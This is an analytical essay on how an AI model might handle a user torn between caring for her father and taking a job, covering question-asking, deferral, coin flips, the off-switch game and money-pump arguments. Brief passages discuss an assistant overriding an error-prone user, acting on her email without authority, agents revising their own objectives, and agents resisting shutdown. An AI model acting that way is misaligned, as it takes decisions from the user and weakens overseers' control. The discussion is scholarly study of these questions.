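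It also matters whether people see the options together. In one experiment, people priced one or both of two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, but people who saw only one offered more if it was the smaller, intact one. Without a comparison, it is hard to know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but easy to see that a torn cover is a flaw. Likewise, the user may find it hard to judge what 20 points of care would mean for her father until she sees it beside 90.

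Psychologists have also studied people choosing between job offers. As people moved towards a decision, they came to place more value on the strengths of the job they favoured and less on those of the other job. If the user has begun to lean towards staying, their answer to a question about the importance of care may therefore reflect that leaning rather than an independent reason to stay.

These findings undermine the 7-point value of asking. If the user has no weight for care against work, one wording might lead her to say that care matters more, and another might lead her to say that work does. The assistant would then give an expected total of 62 to Stay after the first wording, or to Move after the second. The calculated gain is the same in both cases, and it would be the same whether the question revealed what she wants or caused her to want it. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information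 Value* (2013) cites a well-known result that perfect information never has negative value, leaving aside what it takes to get it. That is reasonable for facts, since a sensible person can ignore a fact that doesn't help, but it doesn't show that asking is harmless when the question changes what the user wants.

Responding to a question's wording can be rational, because the wording often indicates what the asker thinks. If the assistant asks "how much of your career would you give up for your father?", the user might reasonably infer that giving up some of it is normal. The problem is worse if she regards the assistant as well informed, because she may treat its choice of question as advice.

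The assistant may still have reason to ask. If Chang is right that people resolve some hard choices by committing themselves, a question could give the user a good occasion to do so, and the assistant would be helping her reach the decision she came for. But the assistant should not store her answer as a fact it has discovered about her, and it should tell her what the answer implies before acting on it: "On these scores, that would mean staying. Does that seem right to you?"

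### Facts, limits, weights and regrets

An assistant can ask about facts without resolving the user's value conflict. If she is torn between her career and caring for her father, it might ask whether he would move or whether the employer allows work from home on Fridays. Her answers change the options or their scores, but not how much weight care should get relative to work. The assistant could still influence her by asking about only one side. Five questions about her father's health and none about her career would lead her to think more about reasons to stay.

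Questions about limits, such as "What could you not accept?", let the user set the minimums that satisficing requires. The assistant should ask about both criteria, because a limit on only one can determine the choice, and it should let her say that she has no firm limit.

Questions about weights seem to offer the most information, but they also interfere the most. The question worth 7 points restates the user's original problem. On the scores in the table, giving care a weight of at least 0.5 means finding Stay at least as good as Move, so if she could answer the question as the assistant intends it, she would have little need for the assistant.

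The question also has a different meaning in ordinary English. Many people would agree that a parent matters more than a job without meaning that this particular loss of care outweighs this particular loss of work. If they said yes, the assistant would still recommend staying. The cutoff also depends on how the criteria are scaled, so the same yes might not decide between the options if the table used different scales.

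Some methods ask about gambles instead. A standard version would ask whether she would rather stay for certain or take a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome on both criteria and a 40% chance of the worst. If the best outcome scores 100 overall and the worst scores 0, preferring to stay implies a weight on care of at least 0.57. But she might prefer to stay only because she refuses to gamble with her father's care, and the system would record that refusal as a view about how much care matters compared with work.

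A better approach is to ask the user how many points of work she would give up for 10 points of care, and how many points of care for 10 points of work, using concrete examples such as evenings at home and steps in seniority. If she had a settled weight of 0.6 on care, she would give up as many as 15 points of work or about 7 of care. If she would instead give up no more than 5 points either way, her first answer fits a weight of one third on care and her second a weight of two thirds. A system that assumes a single weight would treat these answers as inconsistent, but an assistant can treat them as the ends of a range she hasn't narrowed. The range will be rough, because people also tend to resist giving up anything they already have.

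Questions about a single criterion are easier to answer. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, recommend asking mostly about small groups of features, because people struggle to compare options that differ on more than five or six. In another simulation of car rental, such questions cut the worst shortfall from 0.30 to 0.05 within 40 questions, but only strategies that also asked about complete options reduced it to zero. Similarly, in the job example, the assistant can improve the care scores by asking the user whether a daily phone call does her father more good than a weekly visit, but it cannot learn how care compares with work from such questions, however many it asks.

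To answer "Which choice would you regret more in ten years?", the user has to predict a feeling. This has little to do with minimax regret. Boutilier and colleagues use "regret" for how far a recommendation might fall short given what the system doesn't know, and they say explicitly that they are not modelling anyone's feelings. The question can be useful if it helps her notice that only one of the losses would be permanent. It can also favour whichever loss is easier to picture, such as a fall at home while she is in another city rather than a career that slowly stalls. The assistant can reduce this problem by asking her to imagine regretting each choice in turn. It should leave her to decide what her answers mean, because converting them into a weight would amount to asking a weight question without telling her.

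### Language models that ask questions

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models calculate during a conversation whether to ask the user a question. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each candidate question, it predicts the possible answers, revises its probabilities after each one, and estimates how much asking would improve its final choice. It then subtracts a fixed penalty for asking. If the best question is still worth asking, the model asks it. Otherwise, the model acts.

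The experiments tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. The models had to guess which of 100 animals someone had in mind, diagnose one of 15 diseases from records of real conversations between doctors and patients, predict which of three flights a user would prefer after seeing five earlier choices, and buy a product from a request with details missing. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. The alternatives were never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, asking whenever the model judged it necessary, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

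By the researchers' count, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives for each condition. Telling a model to ask when it needed to gave inconsistent results that were worse than those of the more structured methods. The figures for Gemini on the animal and disease tasks together show how much depends on the cost of a question:

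| Cost per question | Score with value of information | Best alternative's score | Best alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Confidence threshold |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Confidence threshold |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Fixed number |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Confidence threshold |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Never asking |

In the last row, the model's questions lowered its score more than the answers raised it, though it could have scored 0 by asking nothing. The method is supposed to prevent this mistake. Inaccurate probabilities may be the cause, since both models were less well calibrated on diseases than on animals. A model that overestimates how much it will learn from an answer will ask too often.

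Failing to ask was also a mistake, because without questions the models almost never identified the right animal or disease. However, the scores combine the penalties for needless and missing questions, so they don't show how often either mistake occurred. The researchers also supplied the candidate questions in advance, so the tests measured how well a model decides when to ask, not whether it can think of a good question.

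None of the four tasks involves an unresolved value conflict. The flight task comes closest, because a traveller may care about both price and the number of stops. But each simulated traveller had a fixed formula for combining such features, so there was always a right flight. The missing details in the other tasks also had right answers. The results therefore support asking a question when a user has left something out, but the tasks didn't test whether asking helps a user who hasn't made up her mind.

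A test of value conflict would need simulated users who give their values a range of weights instead of following a formula. Such a user would answer differently depending on the wording, or say that she didn't know, and a good assistant would leave both options, Stay and Move, open. Existing tests instead reward a model for arriving at one choice.

A user's answer may inform an assistant without authorizing it to act. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps a ledger alongside its beliefs about the user. An answer can change the system's beliefs, but changes the ledger only if the answer contains a verified permission. If the user says that care matters more to her, an assistant designed this way would not treat that as permission to turn down the job.

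### When to stop asking

Under the standard theory, an assistant stops asking when no remaining question would help enough to justify the burden of asking it. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) suggests using the value of the best remaining question to decide when to stop. Methods based on regret stop when the worst shortfall drops below a chosen limit. A system can also pick its questions by a simpler method and calculate regret only to decide when to stop, as *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out. The chosen limit can determine the advice. In the job example, a limit of 25 points would let the assistant recommend the split week without asking anything. A limit of 20 would make it ask about her weight, after which it would recommend Stay or Move.

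Neither rule works well when the user can't answer. Suppose she responds to the question about care and work with "I don't know". If the assistant learns nothing from this, another version of the question still seems to be worth 7 points, so it asks again. It will stop only when it reaches a limit on the number of questions or when she picks a side to end the conversation, and an answer given for that reason has all the faults of a forced choice.

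Boutilier and colleagues briefly suggest that a user who says "I don't know" may be nearly indifferent, and that the system could then assume that the two options are close in value. This is a mistake for an unresolved user. If the assistant assumes that Stay and Move are within 7 points of each other, the range for her weight narrows from 0.3–0.7 to 0.45–0.55, and each option now falls short by at most 7 points. When the neighbour offers to sit with her father one afternoon a week, Stay's worst shortfall drops to 6.1 and Move's rises to 8.1. The assistant therefore recommends staying, because it has treated her as indifferent, even though the offer does not settle the choice for her.

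Flanigan and Si's method extracts much more information from undecided answers, but it has a related drawback. In their simulations, when the system could use such answers, it deliberately asked some questions that its user would be unable to decide. If a user has no settled weight, the assistant would keep asking her about the choice she finds hardest.

It is safer for the assistant to leave her range unchanged and remember that it has asked. It could ask the question once more in the opposite direction, in case the first wording was the problem, and accept a second "I don't know" as her answer. It can still ask about facts, such as whether her father would agree to move, which are worth knowing even if she never settles on a weight.

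Dong and colleagues say that users should always be able to skip a question. If she skipped it, their method would choose for her, using the probabilities it already had. An assistant that accepts "I don't know" would instead show her Stay, Move and the split week, along with the downsides of each for her father and her career, and make no recommendation.

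## Deferring the decision or handing it back

Suppose the user has said "I don't know" twice, and the assistant has shown her Stay, Move and the split week without recommending any. The new employer still wants an answer by Friday. The remaining rule is to defer, but "defer" can mean four different acts, which leave her in different positions.

She can ask the employer for two more weeks, which keeps her options open only if the employer agrees. If the assistant has been acting for her, for example by writing and sending her letters, it can return the choice to her. That changes who decides, but the Friday deadline remains. She can keep her present arrangement and let the offer lapse, which is the same as choosing Stay, even if it feels like not choosing. Or she can take a reversible step, such as a trial month in the new city on unpaid leave from her current job.

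A trial month keeps both options open, but it isn't neutral between them. For that month, her father would get the level of care he would have if she moved, and if he had a bad fall, nobody could undo it. By the end, she might also have colleagues she would be sorry to leave. An assistant that suggests a trial should point out which parts would be hard to undo.

### The inertia rule

*Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002; first circulated in 1986) gives a formal rule for keeping the present arrangement when a person's preferences are incomplete. Bewley's inertia assumption is that there is a status quo, which a person gives up only for an alternative she prefers. He was writing about uncertainty, where a person may be unable to assign precise probabilities to what will happen. The rule can be adapted to unsettled values if "prefers" means that the alternative has a higher total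 at every permissible weight.

The user's status quo is Stay. Neither Move nor the split week beats it at every weight from 0.3 to 0.7, so she stays. If she had taken the job a year ago, before her father's health failed, and were now deciding whether to come back, the rule would keep her in the new city, given the same scores and range of weights. If she were already splitting her week, she would continue. The rule would have her abandon the status quo only if it were the daily commute, and even then it doesn't determine which of the other three options she should take.

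The rule doesn't require a single weight because the default has the same effect. With Stay as the default, she would leave only if Move's care score rose from 20 to above 60, and with Move as the default, she would come back only if Stay's work score rose from 20 to above 60.

Other people often control the default. Suppose she already worked for this company, and it told her that her transfer would take effect next month unless she objected. Stay would still be the option that preserved her present life, but doing nothing would now lead to Move. Whoever programs the rule into an assistant has to decide whether the status quo is her present life or the result of doing nothing, and that decision determines the advice.

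People already lean towards the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status quo bias in decision making*, found that people in experiments stuck with the status quo disproportionately often, and that the bias was also substantial in university staff's choices of health plans and retirement programmes. An assistant that followed the inertia rule would reinforce this tendency.

Sticking with a default can still be sensible. *On Deciding When to Decide* (Gilboa and Wang, 2017) gives the example of an employee who knows little about pensions. She might do well to accept the default contribution if she thinks a benevolent administrator set it to what most people choose, though copying can also spread a poor choice. This defence works when the default reflects information that the person lacks. It doesn't apply to the user's present life, because nobody designed that life as a recommendation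 about how to weigh her father against her career.

### What waiting is worth

Waiting can be valuable when relevant information will arrive soon. Suppose Move's care score of 20 averages two possibilities. There is a one in four chance that a day centre will accept her father, which would raise the score to 65. Otherwise it will be 5. The centre will tell her in ten days, and its answer won't affect the other scores. If she has to reply to the employer by Friday, she must use the average score, but if the employer gives her two more weeks, she can decide after she hears from the centre.

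| Weight on care | Best total if she decides now | Average total if she waits | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 69 (Move) | 69 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 55 (Stay or Move) | 60.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.7 | 69 (Stay) | 69.9 | 0.9 |

At a weight of 0.5, good news raises Move's total to 77.5, and she moves. Bad news lowers it to 47.5, and she stays, which has a total of 55. Waiting therefore has an expected total of 60.6 (a quarter of 77.5 plus three quarters of 55), 5.6 points more than deciding now. This gain is the option value of waiting, and it exists because the news could change what she does. At a weight of 0.3, she would move whatever the centre said, so waiting gains her nothing.

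Waiting doesn't lower the total at any weight in her range. If two more weeks of uncertainty are no great burden, the assistant can suggest that she ask for more time, and it doesn't have to settle the tradeoff to do so. The centre's decision might end the conflict, because if it accepts her father, Move scores higher than Stay at every permissible weight.

This changes if the request carries a risk. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the employer responds by withdrawing the offer, leaving only Stay. At a weight of 0.5 on care, waiting still gains about 5 points, and at 0.7 it gains 0.8, but at 0.3 it now loses 2.8. Whether to wait is now itself a hard choice between the same two values. An assistant that tells her to wait "just to be safe" favors the higher weights on care.

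People also pay to wait for news that probably wouldn't change their choice. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) describes an experiment in which students imagined that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii, but the offer expired the day before the results came out. Among students who didn't know their result, 61% chose to pay a non-refundable $5 to hold the price until they did, and 32% bought the holiday outright. Among other students, 54% of those told that they had passed bought it, as did 57% of those told that they had failed. The researchers attribute this to people wanting a definite reason to go, which would be a reward if they passed and a consolation if they failed. The user might likewise want to hear from the day centre so that she can explain her decision, even if she would make the same one either way.

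A deadline limits how long the user can defer the decision. If the employer refuses to extend it, a user who is still undecided on Friday evening gets Stay by default. The assistant should say so beforehand and list letting the offer lapse as an option, with its scores of 90 for care and 20 for work.

In *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, Dhar and Nowlis found over five studies that time pressure made people less likely to defer a choice when conflict was high, but not when it was low. They attribute part of the effect to people's greater use of noncompensatory rules, such as satisficing's minimum scores. A user who decides because of a Friday afternoon deadline may therefore have changed her method without settling how much care is worth relative to work.

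### Experiments on putting off a choice

If people always picked the option with the highest value, a second good option could never make them more likely to put off choosing. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir tested this in *Choice under Conflict* (1992). They asked students to imagine passing a shop with a one-day sale of CD players. The students could buy a player or wait until they had learned more about the various models. Three groups saw different offers:

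| Players on offer | Bought the Sony | Bought the Aiwa | Waited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sony at $99 | 66% | – | 34% |
| Sony at $99, better Aiwa at $169 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| Sony at $99, inferior Aiwa at $105 | 73% | 3% | 24% |

Adding a good competitor made waiting more common, while adding a poor one made it less common. Seeing two bargains may have led students to expect more elsewhere. Another experiment removed the chance to search. Students who had earned $1.50 could swap it for a metal pen, and 75% did. When a pair of plastic pens was also on offer, only 47% took either prize. The rest kept the money, which was the default.

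Tversky and Shafir also charged people for looking further. Some students chose between two gambles that involved a tradeoff, a 65% chance of $15 or a 30% chance of $35. Others chose between a 65% chance of $15 and a 65% chance of $14. Either group could pay $1 to add another gamble, drawn at random from a list they had already seen. A second version offered student flats that differed in rent and distance from campus, and students who kept searching risked losing them. On average, students asked for another option 64% of the time when there was a tradeoff, compared with 40% when one option was plainly better.

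In *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, Dhar (1997) found similar effects but explained them differently. In his first study, 190 students considered products such as speakers and laptops. Adding a second, equally attractive product raised the share who bought nothing by 11 percentage points on average, and adding an inferior one lowered it by 14. Whether the two attractive products differed on two features or four made no significant difference. Dhar concluded that people put off choosing because the options seem close in overall appeal, not because the tradeoffs are difficult.

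In two of his later studies, deferral rose by 17 points when students first rated how each feature of both options affected their choice, and fell by 15 points when they instead practised putting a dollar value on the features. The practice made little difference when one option was clearly better. An assistant that goes through every advantage of staying and moving might therefore make the user more likely to put off the decision, while one that asks her to put a dollar value on an evening with her father might get her to decide quickly. The second approach works by giving her a rate of exchange that she may not have had before.

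In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023) reexamined the published data on this effect and ran 40 direct and conceptual replications with 26,703 participants in total. They concluded that their results cast doubt on whether the earlier findings replicate. Simonson is unlikely to be a hostile critic, since he co-wrote the 1993 review with Shafir and Tversky and co-supervised Dhar's dissertation. People may still put off hard choices in daily life, but the percentages above are weak evidence for it.

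People also put off decisions for reasons other than a value conflict. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* reports seven experiments in which people deferred important decisions more often, even when deferring put them at a disadvantage and gave them no extra flexibility. The psychologist Sudeep Bhatia, quoted in Medical Xpress (2016), explains the findings with a simple model in which people defer a choice if they haven't made it by a certain time. On his account, a user who puts off replying to the employer may only have run out of time, so the assistant shouldn't take the delay alone as evidence that her values conflict.

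### When the assistant has authority to act

So far the user has been the one deferring, but an assistant with access to her email could also accept or decline the job for her. According to Wang, once an AI agent has identified a choice as hard, it can defer to a human, pick arbitrarily, or resolve the conflict by changing its own objectives until it prefers one option.

According to Wang, Ruth Chang holds that a machine facing a hard choice should "halt its processing and await human input". This is a common proposal in AI safety, and it leaves the value tradeoff with a person. Wang's main reservation is that some decisions come too fast or too often to hand back, but this concern hardly applies to a job offer with a deadline days away.

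Laitinen and Sahlgren argue in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* that programming the answer in advance to avoid interruptions doesn't solve the problem. A robot that always takes option P over option R no longer recognises the choice as hard. It may also face a new hard choice when someone offers it P or a slightly better R. And the designers may have no standing to make the decision, just as nobody can decide in advance what a committee will resolve at its meeting. If the user's assistant had a built-in rule to stay when in doubt, its designer would have made the decision about her father without knowing anything about him.

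New conflicts could arise even under a setting the user chose herself. Laitinen and Sahlgren conclude that if she is to make a particular hard choice, the robot has to contact her when that choice arises. They imagine a delivery robot that stops and phones its user, and they accept that this limits how autonomous such robots can be.

### Flipping a coin

The second response, an arbitrary pick, usually means choosing at random. Wang notes that this is faster and uses fewer resources than the alternatives, and may be fairer. Laitinen and Sahlgren also suggest that a robot could treat all the options in a hard choice as good enough and flip a coin, though they say only that the idea deserves a closer look.

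Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that a coin flip is never "intrinsically permissible" in a hard choice, because the options are on a par and that relation never justifies flipping a coin. By contrast, she thinks people may always choose arbitrarily when they are uncertain, cannot compare the options at all, or face a vague concept that they could sharpen either way.

Chang distinguishes intrinsic grounds for flipping a coin from extrinsic ones, such as saving time, so her argument does not rule out a coin flip when a decision cannot wait. Her argument also depends on her theory of parity. If staying and moving are incomparable, as Raz thinks, her own principles permit a coin flip. The small-improvement test gives the same result on both views, so an assistant can't use it to tell whether a coin flip is permissible.

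Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser gave the older defence of arbitrary selection in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). They say that a person chooses when she prefers one option, and picks when she is indifferent, as with identical tins of soup on a shelf. Picking is rational in that case, because someone who insisted on a reason to take one tin over another would go without soup. But this defence relies on indifference, and the small-improvement test showed that this user isn't indifferent between staying and moving.

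Wang takes a position between these. He thinks it entirely appropriate to pick arbitrarily between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday, even though the choice is hard by his definition. For Sartre's student, a coin toss often seems unfitting. On this view, whether a coin toss is acceptable depends on how much is at stake, and the user's decision is much closer to the student's than to the choice of holiday.

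People may not be good at picking arbitrarily. Shafir and colleagues describe a study in which Paul Slovic had people adjust pairs of options until they found them equally attractive. One pair was two gift packages with different amounts of cash and coupons. A week later, 88% of those who had equated the packages chose the one that was better on the feature they considered more important, which gave them a reason to prefer it even though they had set the values to be equal.

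It also matters who decides to use the coin. If the user asks the assistant to flip one, she has chosen to leave the decision to chance, and she can ignore the result if it upsets her. If the assistant picks at random and presents the result as advice, she will look for reasons that don't exist.

### A machine that changes its own objectives

According to Wang, an agent resolves a hard choice when deliberation takes it from having no preference to having one, without any new information. People do this by reconsidering their ends and priorities, and in serious cases they change who they are. A system that flips a coin or goes back to a single weighting selects an option without resolving the choice.

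Wang argues that no known AI system can resolve a choice in this sense. Some systems can modify their own reward models to a limited extent, but only under learning rules that people designed for their own purposes. His argument is based on current technology, and he says it is too early to conclude that AI agents could never resolve choices this way.

Wang makes a conditional case for trying to have AI agents resolve hard choices. If there are hard choices where a human can't step in and a random pick would be inappropriate, resolution is the only response left. He adds that randomising cuts the causal link between an agent's internal states and its actions, which partly releases the agent from responsibility. If we wanted to hold an AI agent accountable for a hard choice, it would have to resolve the choice itself. Wang calls this a big "if", since most philosophers seem sceptical that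 AI agents can be accountable.

The arguments against letting an agent revise its objectives are more immediate. The agent might come to pursue goals that conflict with ours. Limiting how far it can revise its objectives would reduce the danger, but Wang thinks the limit could be hard to set. Changing objectives would also make an already opaque system harder to interpret, and people may want to make some value tradeoffs themselves even if a machine could. He doesn't reach a verdict, and offers these points as a framework for weighing the gains against the risks.

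Even if the assistant deliberated perfectly about the job offer, it would not resolve the user's conflict. It might come to prefer that she stay, but she would still have no preference of her own.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known formal argument that a machine should defer. In its model, a robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide whether to allow it. The action is worth *U* to the human, but the robot is unsure what *U* is. Acting gives the average of *U*, and switching off gives 0. If the human knows *U* and allows the action only when *U* is positive, deferring gives the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by 0, which is never lower than the result of acting or switching off.

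Suppose the assistant has drafted a letter accepting the job. It can send the letter, delete it or leave it for the user to decide. *U* is Move's total minus Stay's, or 70 − 140*w*, which runs from 28 at a weight of 0.3 to −28 at 0.7. If the assistant thinks every weight in that range is equally likely, *U* averages 0, so sending the letter is worth 0, the same as deleting it. Leaving it for her is worth 7, because she would send it in half the cases, for an average gain of 14, and delete it in the other half. A question about her weight was also worth 7 points. In this model, her decision is valuable because it reveals her weight.

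The argument for leaving the decision to her weakens if she makes mistakes. Suppose the assistant has reason to think her weight is between 0.3 and 0.6. Sending the letter is now worth 7 on average, and leaving the decision to her is worth 9.3 if she never errs. If she decides wrongly one time in five, leaving it to her is also worth 7. If she errs more often, the assistant does better by sending the letter without her.

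If a user has no settled weight, there is no true value of *U* for her to know, so she can't reveal one by sending or deleting the letter. An assistant that assumes otherwise will defer, but it will then record whatever she does as her weight. If she changes her mind from day to day, it may instead conclude that she is wrong half the time and override her, which is the danger Benavoli and colleagues warn of.

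An assistant can have a reason to defer even if the user has no hidden preference. Applying Bewley's rule to the assistant's own actions gives one such reason, if the status quo is leaving the decision to the user. The assistant would then act without her only if that were better than leaving the decision to her at every permissible weight. It could turn down the daily commute for her while Stay was available, but it could neither send nor delete the acceptance letter.

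This rule also has a default, because the offer still lapses on Friday if she doesn't reply. If the assistant returns the letter on Tuesday and tells her about the deadline, she has time to decide or to ask for an extension. If it waits until late Friday, she may not see the letter before the offer lapses, and the assistant will have turned down the job for her.

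## Whether these rules stay coherent over a series of choices

An assistant with access to the user's email may make several choices in a row for her, and choices that are each acceptable can add up to a loss. Suppose the neighbour has already promised one afternoon a week, so the user has the improved version of Stay, at 92 for care and 20 for work. On Monday the assistant accepts the new job and tells the neighbour she needn't come. This is acceptable because neither option is better. On Thursday the assistant withdraws the acceptance, which is acceptable for the same reason. But the neighbour has made other plans by then, so the user ends up with the original Stay, at 90 and 20, which is worse than what she had on Sunday.

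Decision theorists call a series of trades like this a money pump, because in the usual version the person pays to end up with something she could have kept for free. The main objection to acting on incomplete preferences is that it can lead a person into such trades.

### The money pump, premise by premise

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, argues that rational preferences must be complete. His simplest pump has the same two swaps as the example, and his analysis of it relies on these premises:

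- The user has no preference between Move and either version of Stay.
- The assistant knows in advance which swaps it will be able to make, so ignorance can't excuse the result.
- It is irrational to end up knowingly with a worse version of something one could have kept for free.
- What it is rational to choose at any point depends only on the options still within reach.
- If a series of choices is irrational, and the person's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices was irrational.
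- Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person will in fact choose later.

By Thursday the improved Stay is no longer available, and the assistant may choose either Move or the original Stay. The mistake must therefore be Monday's swap. The swap was a mistake even if the assistant would have kept the job on Thursday, because whether a choice is a mistake can't depend on what happens later. Gustafsson concludes that, as a precaution, the assistant shouldn't give up an option for a later choice that might leave it with a worse version of that option and can't leave it with anything it prefers.

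An assistant that takes this precaution avoids the loss. Even one that doesn't may avoid it, because nothing compels it to make both swaps. If it decided each swap by a fair coin toss, it would make both a quarter of the time. Gustafsson calls this kind of pump "non-forcing" and accepts that it would be an implausible way to exploit anyone. Such a pump shows only that the assistant's preferences, applied to one choice at a time, don't rule out the loss.

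To get a stronger result, Gustafsson turns the precaution against the person who follows it. In the job example, his second pump consists of four offers, which the user knows about from the start:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Stay at 90, 20 | She gets offer 2 |
| 2 | Stay at 88, 20 | She gets offer 3 |
| 3 | Move at 20, 90 | She gets offer 4 |
| 4 | Move at 20, 88 | She keeps Stay at 92, 20 |

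She can keep the improved Stay by refusing every offer. But her permissible weights don't settle the last choice, so she might accept the worse version of Move. The precaution therefore requires her to accept offer 3, which is better than the worse Move and no worse than the improved Stay. Because she expects to accept offer 3, she sees offer 2 as a choice between Stay at 88, 20 and Move, and she might take either. The precaution then requires her to accept offer 1, because refusing it might leave her with 88, 20 and, given what she expects to do later, can't lead to anything she prefers to offer 1. She loses two points of care and gains nothing in return.

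The argument also needs two substantial premises. The first is that if slightly worsening one option doesn't break the deadlock, some slight worsening of the other doesn't either, which is true of Stay and Move. The second is that preferences are irrational if they force a mistake in any possible situation, however unlikely. Gustafsson says he is not claiming that such situations are likely. The second premise is a defensible standard for ideal rationality, but a designer also needs to know how often an assistant will face such a series of choices and whether a simple rule would prevent the mistake.

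### Never choosing an option worse than one already turned down

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) proposes such a rule, which forbids choosing an option worse than one already turned down. On Monday the assistant turns down the improved Stay by accepting the job. On Thursday it can't go back to the original Stay, which is worse than the improved one, so it keeps the job. The user ends up with Move, which is no worse than what she had.

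The assistant has to remember the whole series of choices. It could still go from Move to the split week, which isn't worse overall than the improved Stay because it scores higher (45 to 41.6) when care has a weight of 0.3. But it couldn't then go from the split week to the original Stay, even though the last option it turned down was Move.

The rule also solves the problem raised by the four offers. After refusing Stay at 90, 20, the user won't accept it at 88, 20, and after refusing Move at 20, 90, she won't accept it at 20, 88. Refusing offer 1 can now lead only to Move or to the improved Stay, so the precaution no longer requires her to accept offer 1.

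Thornley shows that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what trades are coming, and can predict its own later choices. If the rule excluded one of two remaining options as worse than something the agent had turned down, and the agent liked the other option even less, both would be worse than the option it had turned down. An agent that foresaw this would not have turned that option down.

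The drawback of the rule is that it makes choices depend on history. Two users with identical values may face the same choice between Move and the original Stay, and the assistant may pick Stay for one but not for the other, only because the other once had the neighbour's help. Gustafsson would call that help a sunk cost by Thursday, since it is no longer available and so arguably should not count.

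Thornley answers that the past acts only as a tiebreaker. Someone with circular preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, can also escape a money pump by sticking to a plan, but at some point she has to refuse a swap she wants, which a user with incomplete preferences never has to do. I think this answer is enough for an assistant, which is responsible for the whole week's work, not just Thursday's email. A user who asked why she had lost her neighbour's help would not be satisfied to hear that each step was permissible.

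However, the guarantee holds only while the facts stay as the assistant expected. If the new job turns out badly and its work score falls from 90 to 40, the original Stay beats Move at every permissible weight, by 41 to 34 at one end of the range and 69 to 26 at the other. The rule, applied literally, would still keep her in the new city, because the original Stay is worse than the version of Stay she gave up. An assistant should therefore set aside old refusals when unexpected news changes the scores.

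### Whether the rule fills in the missing preferences

Bewley's inertia rule avoids Monday's mistake by never making the first swap. It fails when the offers come in the opposite order. Suppose the user has the original Stay, and her present employer will offer better terms only after she accepts the new job. An assistant that swaps only for something she prefers never accepts the job, so she never gets the better terms.

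Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, use this kind of loss to argue that incomplete preferences tend not to last. They imagine two people who must agree on a pizza, each with a veto. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about where anchovy ranks. Between them they block swaps from mushroom to anchovy and from anchovy to pepperoni, so they never get from mushroom to pepperoni, though both would like to. If each gives up one veto, with suitable probabilities, pepperoni becomes more likely and mushroom less likely, while the chance of anchovy stays the same. This arrangement completes their joint preferences.

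A similar contract could cover 100 users, 50 of whom start with the original Stay and 50 with Move. The first group can swap to Move, and then everyone who has Move can swap to the improved Stay. Under the inertia rule nobody swaps. If the assistant instead always makes the first swap and makes the second swap half the time, 50 users end up with Move, as before, and the other 50 have the improved Stay instead of the original. This is a clear gain for a designer, or for a user who doesn't yet know which group she will be in, but not for a user who already has Stay. She trades it for an even chance of Move or the improved Stay, and at a weight of 0.7 that gamble averages 55.7, compared with her present 69.

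Thornley replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the loss comes from the veto, not from incompleteness. He proposed a broader rule called Caprice, which excludes any series of trades if another available series ends in something better, and lets the agent choose freely among the rest. An agent that knows better terms will follow would accept the job without first coming to prefer it. An agent that doesn't know will never find out what it missed, so it has no reason to change. Wentworth objected that real agents usually don't know which offers are coming. Thornley responded by treating an uncertain offer as a gamble, and pointed out that committing in advance doesn't always help. If Stay and Move are equally likely to be the option that leads to a better version of the other, an agent that commits to either one has an even chance of missing an improvement.

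A commenter asked whether Caprice completes an agent's preferences slowly, one decision at a time. Thornley agreed that it moves in that direction, but said completion might take a very long time or never happen. He also conceded a "serious limitation", which is that an agent has no clear reason to protect the gaps in its preferences, since filling one in wouldn't lead it to do anything it currently disprefers. This matters to him because he hopes to use such gaps to build AI agents that don't resist being shut down.

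*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives a more formal defence, proving that an agent can avoid every dominated outcome by choosing among acceptable plans and never taking one that another acceptable plan previously beat. Petersen denies that following this rule completes the agent's preferences. If a mule that can't compare hay with water sets off towards the hay, an observer can then predict where it will end up, but the mule still doesn't prefer hay to water. When options appear that the agent had never considered, its earlier choices can restrict later ones. But Petersen proves that if the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare options only within a group, at least one option from each group stays open.

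Wentworth replied that this moves the problem to the start, because once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences. For shutdown, he cares about how the agent behaves, not which plans were once permissible. Petersen answered that one choice reveals little, because an agent that picks Move today might pick the improved Stay if offered the same set again.

Within a planned series of choices, an observer may be unable to tell the user's assistant from one that gives care and work fixed weights. A further choice can reveal the difference. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent swaps Stay for Move, swaps back, and then refuses a slightly improved Move. By the small-improvement test, this pattern reveals incomplete preferences, and Caprice allows it. Caprice therefore limits what the assistant may do next without setting a general exchange rate between care and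 work.

### A bonus in an unknown place

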